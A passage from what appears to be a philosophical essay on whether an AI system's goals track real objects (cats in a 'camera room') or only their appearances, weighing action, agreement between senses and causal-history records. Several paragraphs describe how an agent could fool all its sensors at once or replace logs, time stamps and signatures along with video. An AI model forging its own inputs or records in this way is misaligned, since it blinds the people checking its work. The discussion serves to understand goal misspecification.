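Several of the repairs involve touching or moving something, which suggests adding action to the requirements for reference. Anderson's *Representation, evolution, and embodiment* defends a "guidance theory" on which a representation gets its content from its function of guiding action. A system that has to pick up cups can't treat a cup and a picture of a cup alike for long, because when it tries to grasp the picture it touches only paper.

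This is good evidence about what a system's world-model contains, but weaker evidence about which part of the model a concept or goal is about. In the camera room, an agent whose goal is only to have animal shapes in the frame may still skillfully shut a real door on real animals.

A system can also act on appearances alone, without affecting any real object. A robot controller training in a simulator pushes thousands of virtual cups, and each cup moves as it should. The controller's actions have effects, and it learns from its failures, but no real cup is involved.

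### Agreement between senses

Requiring sight, sound and touch to agree would catch most ordinary fakes, such as a photograph of a cat, which doesn't purr, or a recording of purring, which isn't warm. Suppose one scene in 1,000 is a fake and each sense misses one fake in ten. If the misses are independent, one fake in 1,000 gets past all three senses. Assuming real scenes always pass, about one in a million of the scenes that pass is a fake.

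The figure assumes that each sense is fooled independently of the others. If a single device produces the sights, sounds and pressures together, so that whatever fools one sense fools the rest, a fake still passes one time in ten. About one in 10,000 of the scenes that pass is then a fake, which is no better than with one sense. A capable agent with access to all of its own sensors could fool them together in this way.

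Even perfect agreement would not show what the system was tracking. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's discussion of Fodor's theory, adding more sensory routes changes the problem without solving it. The system's target might be the cat, or a combination of a certain look, sound and feel. A heated toy with a good loudspeaker would satisfy the goal of maintaining that combination.

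### A record of causal history

Judy and Trudy are identical twins. A photograph of Judy looks just as much like Trudy, but it is a photograph of Judy because she stood in front of the camera. Dennis Stampe used this example to argue that resemblance can't determine what a picture is of. It suggests the third addition, having a system record how each of its representations came about. That would help with the owner's cat and its twin, since the representation came from only one of them.

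But the image of Judy on the film is also part of the photograph's history, and so is the light that made it. A complete and accurate record of how a "cat" variable developed would mention frames wherever it mentioned cats, so it wouldn't settle which of them the variable refers to. Having the right source isn't enough either. The recording in the camera room does come from the three animals, but it is out of date, so the system would also have to check that the animals were producing the frames *now*.

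Records such as logs, time stamps and digital signatures are also data that a system reads through its own inputs, so an agent that can replace the video may be able to replace the log. A goal of keeping the record in order could be as misdirected as a goal of keeping the picture in order.

The history itself, unlike the record, can't be forged. Many function theorists rely on it. Godfrey-Smith (1998), in *Semantics, teleological (teleosemantics)*, notes that their theories are controversial because they make the content of present thoughts depend on the past. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, supporters of these theories tend to accept that two physically identical beings can differ in what their mental states refer to.

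Imagine that one network trains on film of real cats and another on computer-generated cats, and that by coincidence they end up with exactly the same settings. If what a concept refers to depends on its history, the first network may have a concept of cats and the second a concept of something in a computer. But either network would make the same choices if it were in charge of the camera room, including whether to play the recording. The difference in history might therefore change what the concept refers to without changing what happens to the cat.
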